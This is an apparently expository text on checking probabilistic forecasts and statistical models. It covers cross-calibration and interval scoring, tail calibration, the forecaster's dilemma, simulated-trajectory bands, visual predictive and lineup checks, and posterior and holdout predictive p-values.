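Rival forecasters can supply information that one forecaster has missed. Strähl and Ziegel (2017), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecaster *cross-calibrated* with respect to a group if the forecaster's PIT values are uniform whatever the group predicted. They tested this by using regression to check whether the forecasts help predict which outcomes fall below a given quantile. The table shows how often their 5% test rejected three of the forecasters from the simulation, using only 50 forecasts each.

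| Forecaster | PIT values alone | Given own forecast | Given own and ideal forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Climatological | 5% | 5% | 99.7% |
| Unfocused | 5% | 17% | 64% |

The group must include the forecaster being tested. When the group contained only the ideal forecast, the test rejected the unfocused forecaster just 5% of the time, because the upward and downward shifts still cancel for any value of m.

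Strähl and Ziegel applied a second test, which regresses transformed PIT values on the forecasts' parameters, to the Bank of England's forecasts of inflation one quarter ahead. For 45 forecasts of retail-price inflation between 1993 and 2004, the p-value was 0.68 using the PIT values alone and 0.02 when the test also took the Bank's own forecasts into account. The forecasts therefore looked calibrated on average, but not conditional on what the Bank had predicted. Such tests can reject auto-calibration with fairly little data, contrary to its reputation, though passing one is weaker evidence than failing one.

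Strähl and Ziegel note that some statisticians do not accept sharpness as a separate requirement, and their own result partly supports this view. A forecaster who is cross-calibrated with respect to the whole group, including themselves, has made the best use of everyone's forecasts, so no rival can have a better expected score. In practice there may be no such forecaster, so users still need a way to rank imperfect ones.

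### Scoring an interval

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number. It is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in. For a central interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, the usual choice is the *interval score*. For an outcome y, it is

- u − l if y is inside the interval,
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below it, and
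- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above it.

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the penalty is 20 for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval. If the outcome is 12, the interval from 0 to 10 scores 10 + 20 × 2 = 50, and the interval from −5 to 15 scores 20, its width. If the outcome is 5, the scores are 10 and 20, so the narrower interval scores better.

The factor 2/α ensures that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they believe. Raising the upper end of an interval by a small amount d adds d to the width, but reduces the penalty by (2/α)d if the outcome lies above the interval. The expected reduction equals the added width when the probability of such an outcome is α/2, the correct probability for a central interval. If the probability is higher, the forecaster can improve the expected score by raising the upper end,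 and if it is lower, by reducing it.

The *weighted interval score* covers several intervals and the median. As Bracher and colleagues define it for K intervals with miss rates α₁ to α_K, it is

[½|y − median| + Σ(αₖ/2)ISₖ] / (K + ½),

where ISₖ is the interval score of the k-th interval. Suppose the forecast with the 90% interval from 0 to 10 has a median of 5 and a 50% interval from 3 to 7. For an outcome of 12, the 50% interval scores 4 + 4 × 5 = 24. The weighted score is (3.5 + 0.05 × 50 + 0.25 × 24)/2.5, or 4.8. If the wider forecast has the same median and a 50% interval from 1 to 9, its score is 3.8.

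The weights αₖ/2 cancel the factors 2/αₖ, so each unit of distance outside an interval adds the same penalty, whichever interval it is. If all the intervals shrink to a single point, the score becomes the absolute error, 7 in this case. With many evenly spaced levels, it approaches the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which is the area under the squared difference between the predictive distribution function and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome. An analyst can split the weighted score into width, overprediction and underprediction to see why one forecast scored better than another.

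In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, the average CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's, 0.63 for the unfocused one and 0.78 for the climatological one. For the wind forecasts, it was 0.97 m/s for the regime-switching method, 1.12 for the autoregressive method and 1.20 for persistence. Persistence had a flatter histogram, but its wide intervals still gave it the worst score.

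Proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, with means of 60 and 80, when the outcome is 190. The forecast with mean 60 gets the better logarithmic score, which uses only the probability given to the actual outcome, because its distribution is more spread out and gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The forecast with mean 80 gets the better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better), because its quantiles are generally closer to 190. If the count were of hospital beds needed, the second forecast would have led to better preparation, so a score based on distance seems more useful there.

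### Isolating conditional miscalibration

An average score does not tell a forecaster whether to look for better information or to correct the way existing information becomes an interval. In their 2025 paper on interval forecasts, Allen and colleagues separate the two by writing the average interval score as

uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

*Uncertainty* is the score of the best constant interval. To find the other two terms, the analyst replaces each issued interval with the correct quantiles of the outcome given that interval. *Miscalibration* is the improvement in score from this replacement, and *discrimination* is how much better the corrected intervals score than the constant one.

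Suppose a forecaster in the simulation knows m but always forecasts 1 too high. For 90% intervals, the expected score is 5.8 − 1.7 + 2.3 = 6.4, worse than the climatological forecaster's 5.8. But the discrimination term, 1.7, is as large as the ideal forecaster's, so the biased forecasts contain just as much information. Subtracting 1 from every forecast would lower the score to 4.1.

With real data, the analyst has to estimate the correct quantiles. Allen and colleagues assume that when both ends of one interval are higher than those of another, its outcomes tend to be higher too. They fit the outcome distributions under this restriction, using isotonic distributional regression, so they measure a property slightly weaker than auto-calibration. The estimates typically need at least 500 cases, and they become less reliable when many intervals lie inside one another, because the restriction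 does not order such pairs. A forecaster who knows m exactly but issues N(−m, 1) gets a discrimination term of zero, because the intervals rise as the outcomes fall. On three real datasets, Allen and colleagues found conditional miscalibration in machine-learning intervals whose overall coverage was about right.

### Calibration in the tails

A forecast can be calibrated overall but unreliable for extreme outcomes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, check two things above a high threshold t. The first is *occurrence*: the number of outcomes above t, divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities of exceeding t, should be close to 1. The second is *severity*. For each outcome y above t, the analyst calculates

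(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the PIT value within the part of the distribution above t. These values should be uniform. Tail calibration requires both properties to hold as t rises towards the highest possible outcome.

A forecaster can pass the ordinary calibration test, a flat histogram of PIT values, and still give an event the wrong probability on average. Suppose outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1, and a forecaster issues, with equal probability, either a uniform distribution from 0 to 2 or one from −1 to 1. The first produces PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the second produces values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so the histogram is flat. But an outcome above 0.9 has a true probability of 10%, while the two forecasts give it 55% and 5%, an average of 30%.

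Average scores can miss such faults too. Allen, Koh and colleagues examined 81,548 one-day forecasts of precipitation at 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected a weather model's output using either a logistic distribution or a generalised extreme value distribution, which is designed for extremes. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better, but it was badly miscalibrated at high thresholds. The extreme value version was calibrated both overall and in the tail, so it is the better choice for flood planning despite its slightly worse score. The highest threshold was 15 mm, roughly the 99.5th percentile, so only about 400 outcomes would exceed it. A higher threshold would be closer to the extremes that matter but leave fewer outcomes to check. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for tail miscalibration to the quantity a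 model minimises in training.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on the occasions when something extreme happened rewards exaggeration, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Anyone interested in extremes may be tempted to judge forecasts this way. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

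The simulation draws m from N(0, 1/3) and the outcome from N(m, 2/3). An "extremist" knows m but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives the mean squared error over all 10,000 cases and over those with outcomes above 1.64, about the top 5%.

| Forecaster | All cases | Outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. An outcome is usually extreme because a high m coincided with a large, unforeseeable upward shock. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.1, but m averages only 0.7 in those cases. The ideal forecaster is therefore about 1.4 too low on average, while the extremist is only 1.1 too high.

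Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the same effect with supermarket sales. Even if every forecast is right, the items that sold nothing will all look over-forecast, because expected sales are always above zero. The best sellers will mostly look under-forecast. Grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this problem. Items predicted to sell five on average should sell five on average, and a correct forecaster will pass this check at every level of predicted sales.

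For probabilistic forecasts, Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scoring rules that stay proper. One version of the CRPS counts only the part of the area above a threshold but averages it over all occasions, including those when nothing extreme happened, so false alarms still worsen the score. The occurrence check for tail calibration also uses every forecast. The extremist would fail it, because the extremist's forecasts give outcomes above 1.64 an average probability of about 80%, when they happen 5% of the time.

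## How are simulated trajectories compared with the real one by eye?

The checks described so far compare each outcome with its own predictive distribution. A model of a process over time also implies how successive values are connected, such as how long a slump tends to last. An analyst can check this by simulating trajectories from the fitted model and comparing them by eye with the real history.

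In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) trace the idea of comparing simulated and real data by eye to a 1954 study of galaxies. Scott, Shane and Swanson used a model of how galaxies cluster to produce an artificial photographic plate with about 2,700 galaxies, and asked whether it looked like a real one. Their assistants had to plot the galaxies by hand, using printed tables of random numbers.

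### Simulating the trajectories

To check a model against withheld observations, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Draw one full set of parameter values from their estimated uncertainty.
2. Start from the last value before the forecast origin and simulate forward, adding a new random shock at each step, until the end of the withheld period.
3. Repeat both steps a thousand times or more.
4. Plot the paths, or their quantiles at each date, with the real series on top.

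In a Bayesian analysis, the parameter values are drawn from the *posterior distribution*, which gives their probabilities given the fitted data. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks* (Sennhenn-Reulen, 2025) describes the fitting software's output as a table with a row for each draw and a column for each parameter. One artificial dataset is then simulated from each row. The simulation can also cover the fitted period, but this in-sample check is less likely to find faults.

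Holding the parameters fixed at their best estimates makes the simulated paths too similar to one another. Suppose the logarithm of a country's output rises each year by a constant plus an independent normal shock with variance v, and an analyst estimates the constant from 50 years of data. The forecast error after h years has variance hv from the shocks and h²v/50 from the error in the estimated constant. If the simulations hold the constant fixed, their 90% band contains the outcome 87% of the time at ten years and 76% at fifty. To include the estimation error, the analyst must draw a constant for each path and use it for every year of that path. Drawing a new constant every year would let the errors average out, and the fifty-year variance would be 51v instead of 100v.

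Paths simulated without the shocks show only the uncertainty about the average course of the series, so they are too smooth and too close together.

### What the bands hide

A plot of a thousand paths is hard to read, so analysts often show only quantile bands. These bands describe each date separately and don't show how values at different dates are related. Suppose two models both give a standard normal distribution at every date, but one has independent values and the other has a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring values. Their bands are identical, but over 100 steps a path from the independent model crosses its median about 50 times, while one from the correlated model crosses it about 10 times. Plotting a few individual paths from each model makes this difference easy to see.

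Bands can also hide the timing of a take-off. A model might have ownership of a new appliance jump suddenly from 5% of homes to 90%, at a time equally likely to be anywhere between 1950 and 1970. From 1951 to 1969, its 90% band would run from 5% to 90%. A real series that climbed steadily from 5% in 1952 to 90% in 1968 would stay inside the band, even though every simulated path jumps. The average of the simulated paths also climbs steadily, so it is a misleading summary of them.

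It helps to plot a handful of simulated paths in separate panels, on the same scales as the real series. The analyst can then compare how jagged the simulated and real series are, how long they stay above or below their usual level, how many turning points they have and when growth takes off. Volatility may also come in bursts in the real series but not in the simulated ones.

### Pointwise and simultaneous bands

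A *pointwise* 90% band contains 90% of the simulated paths at each date, but far fewer paths stay inside it at every date. With 14 dates and independent errors, a correct model's band contains the whole real series with probability 0.9¹⁴, or 23%, so the series leaves the band at least once 77% of the time. Persistent errors lower that 77%, and it would fall to 10% if each path kept the same quantile throughout.

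A *simultaneous* 90% band contains 90% of the simulated paths in full. To build one, the analyst finds the mean and standard deviation of the simulated values at each date, then records each path's largest distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If c is the 0.9 quantile of these largest distances, the band extends c standard deviations either side of the mean at every date. For skewed distributions, a better method starts with the pointwise quantiles and moves them outwards until 90% of the paths lie wholly inside.

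With 14 independent normal errors, c is 2.67, compared with 1.645 for the pointwise band. Each date then needs a 99.25% interval, which leaves only about 4 in 1,000 paths beyond each edge, so placing the edges reliably may require about 10,000 simulated paths. Under the model, the real series has a 10% chance of leaving a simultaneous 90% band at one or more dates. But this band, like the pointwise one, can contain a series whose roughness or persistence differs from that of the simulated paths.

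### Ranking whole paths

Another approach reduces each path to a single number, then ranks the real path's number among those of the simulated paths. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe several such numbers. The *average rank* is a path's rank among all the paths at each date, averaged over the dates. *Band depth* measures how central a path is by counting the pairs of paths that enclose it at each date and averaging over the dates. The count is the number of paths below it multiplied by the number above. The invented example below has four simulated paths and three dates.

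| Path | Rank at each date | Average rank | Band depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated A | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Simulated B | 1, 2, 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Simulated C | 2, 4, 2 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Simulated D | 4, 5, 4 | 4.3 | 2 |
| Real | 5, 1, 5 | 3.7 | 0 |

The real series jumps from the top to the bottom and back. Its average rank is ordinary because the high and low ranks cancel, but its band depth is the lowest of the five. If the model were correct, the real series would be equally likely to take any place in the ordering, so with 99 simulated paths it would be the least central 1% of the time.

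When there are many real series, the analyst can plot a histogram of their ranks. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated 10,000 series of ten values each and compared every one with 50 forecast paths. The series and the forecasts both had a standard normal distribution at every date, so checking any single date could not reveal a fault. Neighbouring values had a correlation of 0.72 in the series, but 0.51 in one set of forecasts and 0.82 in another. For both average rank and band depth, the histogram was U-shaped when the forecasts' correlation was too weak and humped when it was too strong. (The study's labels for the two cases are reversed.) Weakly correlated values tend to cancel within a path, so the averages of the paths in the first set varied less than those of the series, with a standard deviation of 0.52 against 0.66. The series therefore ranked highest or lowest too often.

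A single history gives only one rank, which is much less informative. Average rank and band depth also ignore the order of the dates, so a real series that is far rougher than the simulated ones may have ordinary values of both. Band depth also can't distinguish biased forecasts from ones that are too narrow. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend using several measures and checking individual dates first.

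### Visual predictive checks in pharmacology

Pharmacologists often have short records from many patients instead of one long record, so they can compare simulated quantiles with observed ones, which they call a *visual predictive check*. *A Tutorial on Visual Predictive Checks* (Karlsson and Holford, 2008) describes a version in which the analyst simulates the whole study at least 1,000 times with the original design, groups the measurements into time bins and plots the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of drug concentration in each bin. The outer percentiles are especially useful for checking the random part of the model, such as differences between patients.

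The observed percentiles would vary by chance even if the model were correct. To show by how much, the analyst calculates the percentiles separately for each simulated study. According to *nlmeVPC* (Kang, Ko and Lee, 2023), a paper on software for these checks, the most widely used plot shows a 95% region around each simulated percentile, with the observed percentiles on top.

Extreme percentiles need a lot of data, so Karlsson and Holford suggest reserving the 5th and 95th for studies with more than 500 people. Narrow time bins make the percentiles erratic, and wide ones blur changes over time. If patients drop out, the analyst should simulate that too, because those who remain may differ from those who left. *Multimodal Empirical Bayes Variational Autoencoders for Joint Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Modeling* (2026), which applies the check to tumour growth, ends each treatment group's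 plot when fewer than ten patients remain.

The 95% regions are pointwise, meaning that each is calculated for one percentile in one time bin. *External evaluation of population pharmacokinetic models for tacrolimus in kidney transplant recipients* counted a model as adequate if the observed percentiles fell within these regions. Three percentiles and ten time bins would give 30 comparisons. If these were independent, a correct model would fail at least one 79% of the time. The true figure is lower because the same patients contribute to many of the comparisons, but requiring every observed percentile to fall within its region would still reject many good models.

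Differences in dose cause a further difficulty. If one time bin contains patients on low and high doses, most of the spread may come from the doses, which hides faults in the rest of the model. Bergstrand, Hooker and colleagues (2011), in *Prediction-Corrected Visual Predictive Checks for Diagnosing Nonlinear Mixed-Effects Models*, remove this spread by rescaling the observed and simulated values. A common form of the correction is

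corrected value = value × (median prediction in the bin) / (prediction for this patient and time),

where the prediction is the model's value for a typical patient with the same dose and other recorded characteristics, such as weight. Suppose the median prediction in a bin is 10 mg/L. A patient on a low dose has a prediction of 5 and a measurement of 6, which becomes 12. A patient on a high dose has a prediction of 15 and a measurement of 12, which becomes 8. The corrected values show that the first patient is 20% above the prediction and the second is 20% below.

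The correction also helps when doctors adjust doses in response to measurements. A patient who clears a drug quickly gets more of it, which brings the concentration back towards the target. In the simulation, that patient's high dose goes to an artificial patient who may clear the drug slowly, so the simulated concentrations spread too widely. *Prediction correction*, a report on 173 kidney transplant patients in Brisbane, describes weeks of failed attempts to improve a model of the drug tacrolimus. The uncorrected check kept showing a mismatch in variability, but the corrected one showed a good fit even for the basic model. This suggests the problem was in the uncorrected check, though nobody knows the true model for real patients.

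Ibrahim, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Corrected VPCs*, avoided that uncertainty by simulating the patients. They gave 200 simulated patients a fixed dose and adjusted the interval between doses, from 4 to 48 hours, to reach a target concentration. Both the ordinary and the prediction-corrected checks wrongly indicated a fault in the correct model. Rescaling every value to what it would have been under a fixed 12-hour schedule solved this problem and still revealed faults in deliberately wrong models. Keizer, Bergstrand and Hughes, in *Visual predictive checks for real world data using propensity score matching*, instead change the simulation by matching simulated patients to dosing records rather than pairing them at random.

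### The lineup protocol

Someone who knows which series is real can nearly always find something unusual about it. To address this, Buja and colleagues based their *lineup protocol* on police identity parades. The analyst simulates 19 datasets from the model, plots them the same way as the real data, and puts the real plot in a random position among them. A viewer who has not seen the data picks the plot that looks most different from the others.

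If the model is correct, the real series and the 19 simulated ones are all draws from the same distribution, so the viewer picks the real plot with probability 1/20. Picking it therefore counts as rejecting the model at the 5% level. The probability is the same whatever feature the viewer responds to, so nobody has to name the feature in advance. For withheld data, each simulated path needs its own draw of the parameters. Otherwise, the real path may stand out only because the analyst understated the uncertainty about the parameters.

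Buja and colleagues illustrate the protocol with daily returns on HSBC shares. They tested whether the order of the returns mattered by shuffling them to make seven decoys. The real series should be hard to find for 2005, a calm year with 259 trading days. It is easier to pick out for 1998 to 2005 because volatility surged in 1998 and 2001. Shuffling leaves the distribution of returns unchanged, so a histogram would look the same in every panel. With eight panels, a random guess has a 12.5% chance of being correct, so one viewer's choice is weak evidence.

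More viewers can strengthen the evidence, but by less than if they chose independently. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) reports a lineup of election results in which 12 of 72 viewers picked the real plot from 20. Buja and colleagues propose a binomial calculation, which would give a probability of about 0.0002 for 12 or more correct picks by chance. But this calculation assumes independent choices, and a plot that happens to look odd to one viewer will probably look odd to others. If all the viewers had the same taste, they would all pick the same plot, and the chance of it being the real one would be 1/20 however many viewers there were. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) adjusts the binomial distribution for this dependence.

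Giving each viewer new decoys does not fully solve the problem, because every viewer still sees the same real plot. If K viewers have identical taste, the probability that they all pick the real plot is 1/(19K + 1). For two viewers this is 1/39, whereas the binomial calculation gives 1/400.

The protocol also fails if viewers recognise the data, and analysts can use it on themselves only once. Buja and colleagues suggest that analysts first practise using only simulated plots, to learn how often they see patterns in noise. They call this the Rorschach protocol, after the inkblot test.

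The largest comparison of lineups with ordinary tests used scatterplots of regression residuals, not trajectories. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) collected 7,974 judgments from 443 people. When the relationship was curved but the model was a straight line, a standard test rejected the model in 69% of lineups and viewers rejected it in 32%. When the errors had unequal variance, a standard test rejected it in 76% and viewers in 56%. The tests' extra rejections were not false alarms, because Li and colleagues had built these faults into the data, but they conclude that the standard tests are too sensitive. Whether such small faults matter depends on what the model is for. Each standard test was also poor at detecting faults it was not designed for, while viewers did not need to know what to look for. Lineups are therefore most useful for trajectories that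 look wrong in a way no existing test measures.

*To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) argues that people associate lineups too closely with hypothesis testing. Few models are exactly right, so it is often more useful to learn how the data deviate from the model than whether they do. Viewers can provide some of this information by explaining their choices.

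### Choosing the plot

The usual plot shows the real series in a bold colour over simulated ones in grey, which helps locate a discrepancy. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out that this plot cannot test whether a viewer could tell the real series from the simulated ones, because the colour already identifies it. An analyst who wants to do both should run the lineup first, with every series in the same colour, and draw the overlay afterwards.

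A smoothed density curve can also misrepresent the data by hiding sharp steps and limits in the distribution, as Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*. For example, if yearly changes can't fall below zero, the curve may still extend into negative values. They recommend testing the curve by calculating the PIT values of the plotted data under the smoothed density and checking them for uniformity, with a simultaneous band around the expected line.

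In many cases, Säilynoja and colleagues prefer a *quantile dot plot*, which represents a distribution by 100 stacked dots, each standing for 1% of the probability. The reader can estimate the probability of an extreme value by counting dots. The plot can also show a feature of whole trajectories, such as the date of take-off. If only two dots fall after the real date, the model gives a later take-off a probability of about 2%.

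## How are simulated trajectories turned into a formal test?

In a lineup, a viewer judges whether the real series stands out from the simulated ones. A formal test replaces the viewer with a *test statistic*, a rule that reduces a whole dataset to one number. The most widely used test of this kind in Bayesian work is the *posterior predictive check*, which has these steps:

1. Choose a statistic T, such as the length of the longest slump.
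2. Fit the model to the data y, and simulate several thousand replicate datasets, each from its own posterior draw of the parameters.
3. Compute T for the real data and for each replicate.
4. Report the share of replicates whose T is at least as large as the real one.

This share estimates the posterior predictive p-value, P(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | y). A value near 0 or 1 means the fitted model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect.

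Guttman proposed the check in 1967 and Rubin in 1984. In between, George Box suggested drawing the parameters from the prior distribution instead, which also tests whether the prior suits the data. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) lets the statistic depend on the parameters too. One such statistic is the average squared distance between the data and the values expected under the parameters. For each parameter draw, the analyst computes the statistic for the real data and for the replicate, then reports how often the replicate's value is larger.

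### What each statistic can find

*Regression and Other Stories* (Gelman, Hill and Vehtari, 2021) checks a model of annual US unemployment from 1947 to 2016. The model predicts each year's rate as 1.37 + 0.77 times the previous year's rate, plus a normal shock with a standard deviation of 1.03 percentage points. The statistic is the number of times the series switches between rising and falling. The real series switched 26 times. The 4,000 simulated series had a median of 36 switches, and 99.2% of them had more than 26.

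Changing the model's slope can't correct this. If the slope is φ, successive changes in the simulated rate have a correlation of −(1 − φ)/2 in the long run. This is negative for any φ between 0 and 1, so a rise is more likely to be followed by a fall than by another rise. With φ = 0.77, the expected number of switches between rising and falling is about 36 in 68 opportunities. Actual unemployment, by contrast, tends to keep rising or keep falling for several years.

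Checking the average rate would not have revealed a problem with the fitted equation. Starting from the 1947 rate of 3.9%, the equation gives an expected average of about 5.8% over the 70 years, close to the actual average of 5.78%.

The number of switches has a blind spot of its own. It stays the same if the series is turned upside down, so it can't show that unemployment jumps up in recessions and drifts down slowly afterwards. QuantEcon's *A Linear Model of Unemployment*, an economics lecture, fits the same kind of model to monthly data from 1948 to 2019 and examines the skewness of the residuals. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive if the upper tail is longer. The residuals have a skewness of 0.39, almost five standard errors above the zero implied by normal shocks. (The lecture fixes the parameters at their posterior medians, so this is a simplified version of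 the check.)

The analyst therefore needs to choose statistics that matter for the model's use and, as with coverage tests, to choose them in advance.

### Using the data twice

The posterior predictive check uses the same data to produce the replicates and to test them. This pulls the real statistic towards the centre of the replicates.

The effect is greatest when the statistic is one that the model is fitted to match. Suppose an analyst fits a normal distribution with an unknown mean and almost no prior information. The posterior for the mean is centred on the sample average, so the replicates' averages are too. About half of them will exceed the sample average whatever the data, so the p-value will be close to 0.5.

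For other statistics, the size of the effect depends on r, the correlation across datasets between the statistic and the value the fitted model predicts for it. In large samples, fitting reduces the variance of the gap between the two by a factor of 1 − r². It also raises the variance of the replicates by a factor of 1 + r², because they include uncertainty about the parameters. If the model is correct, the p-value then behaves like

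Φ(Z√((1 − r²)/(1 + r²))),

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ is its distribution function. With r = 0 the p-values are uniform. With r = 0.7, a correct model gets a p-value below 0.05 only about 0.25% of the time, and a wrong model is correspondingly harder to catch.

This problem has little effect on the unemployment check. As the slope increases from 0.61 to 0.93, a range of two standard errors either side of the estimate, the expected number of switches falls only from about 38 to 35, so fitting the model does little to bring the expected number closer to 26.

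Posterior predictive p-values are not always conservative. Meng showed in 1994 that a correct model gets a p-value below α with probability at most 2α, averaged over the prior. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) shows that this bound can be reached, so a check at the 5% level could reject a correct model 10% of the time.

One remedy is to recalibrate the p-value. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, simulate many datasets from the prior and the model, refit the model to each one, and calculate its p-value. If the model and prior are correct, the rank of the real data's p-value among these is uniform. This takes a lot of computation, since a thousand simulated datasets require a thousand refits. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) instead rewrites the model in terms of quantities that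 are independent and uniform if the model is correct, and tests those quantities.

### Do the p-values need to be uniform?

Gelman thinks this criticism mistakes the purpose of the check. In *Comment* (2007), he argues that analysts already know their models are wrong, so the aim is to learn how the model differs from the data, not to reject it at a fixed error rate. A p-value of 0.2 means that, under the fitted model, 20% of future datasets would be at least as extreme as the real one. This is true whether or not p-values are uniform across repeated studies.

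He also prefers to report the size of a discrepancy. In one analysis of elections, 12.6% of seats switched parties, while 95% of the replicates fell between 13.0% and 14.3%. The model clearly failed to match the data, but a difference of about one percentage point had no practical importance.

*Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (Gelman, 2013) gives one case where a p-value that stays near 0.5 is right and one where it is wrong. In the first, a single observation y comes from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. If y is 500, the posterior predictive p-value is 0.486, but the recalibrated one is 3 × 10⁻⁷. The observation contradicts the prior, but the posterior mean is 499.95, so the prior has barely changed the estimate and a warning from the test would be irrelevant to anyone using the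 fitted model.

In the second case, an analyst wants to check the skewness of 1,000 values but has observed only 10. The model fills in the other 990, and the check compares this largely simulated dataset with fully simulated ones, so it will almost never find a fault, even if the 10 real values are badly skewed. Here Gelman accepts that recalibration would help.

He was answering Bayarri and Castellanos, who had objected in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* that p-values bunched around 0.5 usually mean low power. In their *Rejoinder*, they say they do not want a fixed rejection rule either. They use p-values to measure surprise, and warn that casual users will read a posterior predictive p-value as if it were uniformly distributed.

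Gelman's argument works well for an analyst exploring how a model misdescribes existing data, but it is weaker for forecasting. He says the concern is with future uses of the fitted model, and an overfitted model can reproduce the old data while predicting new data badly. In his 2007 comment, he acknowledges "something particularly compelling about external validation and cross-validation".

### The holdout predictive check

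Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, keep the posterior predictive distribution but compare it with withheld observations. The analyst does the following:

1. Split the data into a part for fitting and a withheld part.
2. Fit the model to the first part only.
3. Draw parameter values from the resulting posterior, and simulate a replicate of the withheld part.
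4. Compute the statistic for the replicate and for the withheld data.
5. Repeat the draw, and report how often the replicate's statistic is larger.

They prove that if the model is correct, the p-values approach a uniform distribution as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes independent observations, some regularity conditions, and a statistic whose distribution approaches a normal one, as the distribution of an average usually does.

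The normal model with an unknown mean shows why this works. Suppose each part has n observations with variance σ². The difference between the withheld and fitted averages has variance 2σ²/n, because both averages contain sampling error. The replicates' averages have the same variance around the fitted average, half from simulated noise and half from uncertainty about the mean, so the withheld average behaves like the average of one more replicate.

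Moran and colleagues use the same model to show why recalibration isn't enough. They suppose that the data really come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that averaging more observations does not make the average any less variable. With the average as the statistic, the ordinary posterior predictive p-value still settles at 0.5. The recalibrated p-values are uniform for both normal and Cauchy data, so they don't help distinguish the two. Recalibration rescales a p-value but adds no information about the misfit. In the holdout check, the two averages differ by far more than a normal model allows, and the probability of rejection approaches one. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that a posterior predictive check of the largest value would also have exposed the Cauchy data, but the holdout check relies less on a good choice of statistic.

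### A regression with more coefficients than observations

The main example of overfitting is a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients. Five of the true coefficients are 3.5, and the other 95 come from a standard normal distribution. The model is *ridge regression*, which gives every coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and variance c. The estimates stay close to zero when c is small and increasingly fit the noise as c grows. The statistic is the average squared residual divided by the noise variance, both computed from the same posterior draw.

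Moran and colleagues repeated the checks on 100 simulated datasets for each value of c.

| Check | Small c | Large c |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | p-values close to 0.5 | p-values close to 0.5 |
| Recalibrated posterior predictive | More spread out around 0.5 | No rejection |
| Holdout | Roughly uniform | p-values close to 0: rejection |

With 100 coefficients, the model can fit all 50 observations to within the noise it assumes, so they always look like the replicates. The withheld observations lie much further from the fitted values. A check that draws parameters from the prior also rejects the model, but only at larger values of c.

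The statistic explains part of this result. It measures the withheld data and the replicate against the same drawn coefficients, so errors in those coefficients enlarge the residuals of the withheld data but not those of the replicate. With twice as many coefficients as observations, these errors are large even when the posterior represents their uncertainty accurately. The check could therefore reject a model whose predictive distributions are wide enough to cover the withheld outcomes. Counting how many outcomes fall inside their prediction intervals would distinguish forecasts that are too narrow from those that are only imprecise.

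Withholding data may also reduce the power to detect misspecification, because the model is fitted to a much smaller sample (*LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, 2026). In the unemployment example, the real number of switches is about 2.8 standard deviations below the replicates' average. If the same tendency held in a withheld half of the record, the gap would be only about 2.0 standard deviations. The p-value also depends on which observations the analyst withholds.

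### One split or many

Working independently, Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, arrived at the same test, which they call a *single split predictive check*. They also worked out when it will detect a wrong model. Consider the version of the model that comes closest to the true process:

- If it gives the statistic the wrong average value, the probability of rejection approaches one as the data grow.
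- If it gives the right average value, the probability of rejection can level off below one, however much data there is.

The second result matters when a normal model has an unknown mean and assumes a standard deviation of σ, but the true standard deviation is σ₀. If the statistic is the average, the model can always match the true mean, and the probability that a two-sided 5% check rejects the model approaches 2Φ(−1.96σ/σ₀).

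| True standard deviation ÷ assumed | Long-run chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.01% |
| 1 (correct) | 5% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 84% |

The test therefore almost never detects a model whose variance is too large. The withheld average falls closer to the centre of the replicates than it should, which gives a p-value near 0.5, and a single p-value near 0.5 doesn't look suspicious.

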